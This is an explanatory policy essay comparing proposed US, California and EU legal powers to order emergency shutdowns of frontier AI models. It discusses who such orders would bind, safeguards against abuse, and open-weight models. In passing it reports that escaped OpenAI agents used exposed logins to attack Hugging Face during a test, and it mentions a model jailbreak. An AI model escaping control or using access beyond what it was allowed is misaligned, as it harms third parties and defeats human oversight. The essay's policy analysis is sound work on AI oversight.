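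A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours for that, which would cost $139 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is in the same range as the $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act. The emergency power has no revenue test, so it covers a developer that gives its weights away.

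The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in doing what it prohibits. American courts use nearly the same words to define who must obey an injunction, and they do not normally include people acting independently. The cloud company would have to stop because it sells the model under a contract with the developer. The start-up, the university and the Brazilian host obtained the weights without the developer's involvement, so the order probably would not bind them. For the same reason, Hugging Face would probably have to remove the developer's page but not a stranger's mirror.

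Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act covers model families. An order automatically extends to any version that someone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it does not bind any more people, so if the start-up compressed the model, its version would fall under the order but the start-up itself probably would not. The start-up might be bound if its modification made it a frontier developer in its own right. The bill counts the computing power used for the original training together with that used for later fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether someone who only did the fine-tuning has "trained" the model.

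The bill also affects the substitutes argument from the Fable 5 dispute. A developer could not escape an order by showing that another AI model provides the same information, because the exception covers only information available in similar form from sources other than AI models. However, the weapons clause refers to assistance that is "not publicly available". A developer might argue that help from a rival's open-weight model is public, and a court would have to decide how to reconcile the two passages.

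| Party | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Bound if it supplies the EU | Bound if the technology earned it $500 million the year before | Bound |
| Large cloud company under contract | Not bound as a host | Bound if the technology earned it $500 million the year before | Bound once it knows of the order |
| Start-up hosting open weights | Not bound | Not bound | Probably not bound |
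| University | Not bound | Exempt | Probably not bound |
| Brazilian host | Not bound | Not bound unless very large | Probably not bound |

All three instruments mainly target companies that could already switch off a closed model. An order under the FRONTIER Act would stop the two largest suppliers of the imagined open-weight model, and some of their customers would then move to the start-up and the Brazilian host.

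### California's new proposal

In November 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report with recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown. Four outside experts advised on the report. Developers would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

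Under a California proposal, state officials could order emergency measures, including a shutdown, if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

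CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power to order a shutdown as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This assumes the company can contain it. The article does not mention orders against a host that runs another company's weights. It also reports that companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days. The AI Kill Switch Act would still allow 15 days, which is very slow for a warning meant to trigger an emergency shutdown.

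### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

In early December 2026, Article 93 was in force and none of the American proposals was law. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted to pass it before the Congress ended in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He was about to become chair of the House Democrats' caucus, which would help him if he had to reintroduce the bill.

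According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and published an outline in November. Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The original bill would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for AI developers. Trahan's version would allow stricter state rules.

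Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and encourages "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Some Republicans support a shutdown power, as Moran's sponsorship shows. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

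California's recommendations need legislation too. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and any that pass will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

### The case for a legal power

Rep. Ted Lieu starts his argument from the fact that no US law requires a company to be able to shut down its own model. In his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), he says AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on his website, notes that OpenAI's escaped agents used exposed logins during their attack on Hugging Face, and that a person who did the same would have committed a felony.

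Lieu's office says that the bill addresses both this attack and the Fable 5 dispute, but the bill fits neither case well. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers models that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, whereas the attack began inside a structured test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The Fable 5 order followed a jailbreak that had not killed anyone or caused any known damage, so the jailbreak would count as a covered incident only on a generous reading of "loss of control". Lieu's examples show why a government might want the power, but his bill would need different definitions to cover them.

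Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay days before the government ordered his company to suspend Fable 5. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei argued in it that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic would be among the first companies to receive such orders, which makes his support more credible. But a law that restricted only the largest developers' new models could also protect Anthropic's existing position.

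Another argument for this power is that it could reduce the collective-action problem. Under a common legal deadline, each operator knows that its competitors face the same fine, so it has less reason to wait for them to stop first. This works only if the order reaches every serious competitor, and none of the American proposals clearly ensures that.

A power defined in law can also protect companies from improvised orders. Krikorian, who opposed the Fable 5 order, complained that the government had published no threshold or technical finding and had provided no independent review or way to contest the order's scope. Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to set standards and a process. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because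 of an imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the Fable 5 order under export law would then be unenforceable if the government justified it by such a risk, though officials might give a different reason.

### Fear of political abuse

Opponents worry that officials would use a shutdown power against companies they dislike, and the government's treatment of Anthropic gives them grounds. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* says that the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label, if strictly enforced, might have cut Anthropic off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which could have killed the company. Trump later boasted that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs". TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

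The proposals answer this fear with limits on how an official may act and for how long.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting an under secretary | State officials |
| Grounds | An incident has happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control |
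| Court review | On a petition filed within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order, except on constitutional questions | Available at once |
| End of the order | No fixed date | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | When the danger has passed |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company can first ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. The order stays in force in the meantime. It has no expiry date, so a government that had lost interest in the evidence could leave a model switched off indefinitely unless a court intervened.

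The FRONTIER Act, as written, has better limits. If the secretary issues a provisional order on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, the secretary has 30 days to decide, until day 40. The provisional order lapses on day 45, and the developer can then put the model back on sale unless the secretary has issued a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, until day 135 at the latest, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

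Under the FRONTIER Act, no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, unless the developer claims that the law is unconstitutional. The government withdrew its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, so under the Act the whole episode could have taken place under a provisional order and never come before a judge. A company that earned $500 million a year from a model would lose about $62 million in 45 days, enough for an official to punish it without having to defend the decision in court, though the secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. California's proposal is safer because a judge could suspend an unjustified order within days.

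Both federal bills would allow emergency orders without the outside assessment that Amodei asked for. The FRONTIER Act provides for licensed independent organisations to assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks, but the secretary would not need their assessment to issue an emergency order. If the Commerce Department had published methods for a technical assessment, it would have to prepare one itself for a final order, but not for a provisional one.

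### Requiring more than one signature

Both federal bills let one cabinet member decide alone. The secretary has to consult others, but the FRONTIER Act explicitly lets the secretary act without the under secretary's agreement. Shared authority would make abuse harder. Suppose that a shutdown needed approval from two of three bodies that decide independently, and that each would approve a justified shutdown 90% of the time and an unjustified one 10% of the time (invented figures). A justified shutdown would then be approved about 97% of the time and an unjustified one about 3% of the time.

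| Rule | Justified shutdown goes ahead | Unjustified shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 10% |
| Two named bodies must both agree | 81% | 1% |
| Any two of three must agree | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three can act alone | 99.9% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree makes both a mistaken stop order and a failure to issue a needed one less likely than leaving the decision to one body. The benefit depends on the bodies being independent, and three officials whom the same president appointed and can dismiss would probably make the same mistakes. A federal agency, a technical body whose leaders are protected from dismissal, and a judge would be a better combination, if all three could respond within hours.

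Giving the same power separately to many governments would instead make mistaken shutdowns more likely. If each of the 50 states could order a worldwide shutdown and each independently had a 1% chance of misjudging a safe model, the chance that at least one would shut it down is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, but here a single mistake takes a safe model offline. Lieu has asked the industry whether it would rather be regulated by the federal government or by all 50 states, according to Broadband Breakfast. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further. The FRONTIER Act as introduced might not block a state shutdown law, since its list of subjects closed to the states does not explicitly include emergency shutdowns. An order from California could have worldwide effects because many of the largest developers are based there.

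### Outages, and the switch as a target

A shutdown order can also harm people unconnected to the danger. If a hospital uses the model to sort urgent cases, an order meant to stop a terrorist also cuts off the hospital. Graduated orders are the usual answer. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary restrict a model by user group, purpose or means of access, so an order could close public access and leave the hospital connected. But the company would have to know which customers are hospitals. Anthropic cut off everyone in June because it could not tell foreign users from American ones.

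Another option is to move customers to an earlier version, which the AI Kill Switch Act lists among the measures the department must consider. An older model that the hospital has already tested would be a reasonable fallback, but it would not help if it had the same fault. Opus 4.8, for example, apparently shared part of the behaviour that led to the Fable 5 order. The bill also requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the clause on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident.

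An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that attackers could exploit compulsory shutdown controls, and compares them with the Clipper Chip, as Nvidia's security chief did with kill switches in chips. The comparison fits the AI Kill Switch Act less well, because the Clipper Chip gave the government a way into other people's messages, while the Act requires a company to be able to stop its own model. Companies that run a model on their own servers can mostly do that already, and the government would hold no key. An attacker who took over a company's shutdown controls could still cause an outage, which would affect more services when many products share one model.

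The CyberScoop article recommends compulsory red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These could make an emergency less likely, but none would help a government facing an operator that refused to stop running a dangerous model already on the market.

### Too much power in a few hands

Even an honest government could end up with too much control. In his 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states have always taken control of powerful technologies and will do the same with AI. He accepts that the security risks are real, but fears that the most capable models will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that spread some of the power, which is also the purpose of requiring two signatures.

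Concentrated power can also go unused. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act would put most enforcement under one official appointed by the Commerce Secretary. If that official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could step in, and the bill would stop states from making their own rules on the same subjects. The secretary would personally control the emergency orders, so an administration that prefers self-policing might never issue one. Trahan's rewrite would ease this problem by letting stricter state laws stand.

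Supporters reply that a power can be useful even if it is rarely used. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that building an "off-switch" would not mean shutting down all AI development (openparliament.ca). He used the term for the technical, institutional and legal ability to impose strict limits if there were ever the political will.

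### Open weights as insurance

The Fable 5 order cut off customers in Europe and Asia because of a dispute between an American company and its government. A customer with its own copy of an open-weight model does not face that risk, and many supporters of open weights see this as a main reason to have them. An open letter in July 2026 defended open-weight models while American officials were considering restrictions. For foreign governments, the concern is partly about sovereignty, since any shutdown power in Washington could also affect their hospitals and ministries if these rent American models.

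According to thezvi, one early critic of the FRONTIER Act conceded that it would not end open-source AI but complained that the regulator could move its thresholds. Under the Act, the regulator can only raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would reduce the number of companies covered. The criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act better, because that Act's definitions can change every year.

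The disagreement is about more than thresholds. thezvi argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model regardless of what the government decides. This seems right for a model that helps people design pathogens, because a rule that lets everyone keep a copy as insurance against being cut off also lets people who want to misuse the model keep one.

Most customers that fear losing their supplier need only a backup model good enough to keep their business running. A clinic could rent the best closed model and keep in reserve an older open-weight model whose dangers researchers already understand. This would protect such customers from much of the risk of a sudden order to stop, without requiring developers to publish their most dangerous models. It would work less well for a government that wants to match American capabilities, or for researchers who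 need to study the newest weights.

### A power over every copy

None of these proposals covers all five parties. A law that did would have to forbid anyone to run a listed model, including people who had never dealt with its developer. Even for the narrower powers, lawyers have asked who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call the answers dangerously unclear. A ban on private use would make all three questions harder to settle.

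Such a law could plausibly bind the start-up, which advertises its service, has a bank account and can appeal to a court. It could bind the university too, with an exception for researchers studying the danger under supervision. Stopping the Brazilian host would require an order from Brazil or pressure such as sanctions. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

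Extending the law to copies on private computers would require much more intrusion and achieve less. Investigators cannot see those copies from outside, so they would have to search homes and offices or force software makers to inspect their users' files. Without such searches, a ban would mostly affect people who obey the law. An accountant who uses the model to summarise contracts would delete it, while someone seeking a pathogen would keep it. Lawmakers could make possession a crime for the few models that pose that kind of danger, as they do with some biological agents, and have the ban enforced when investigators find a copy during another case.
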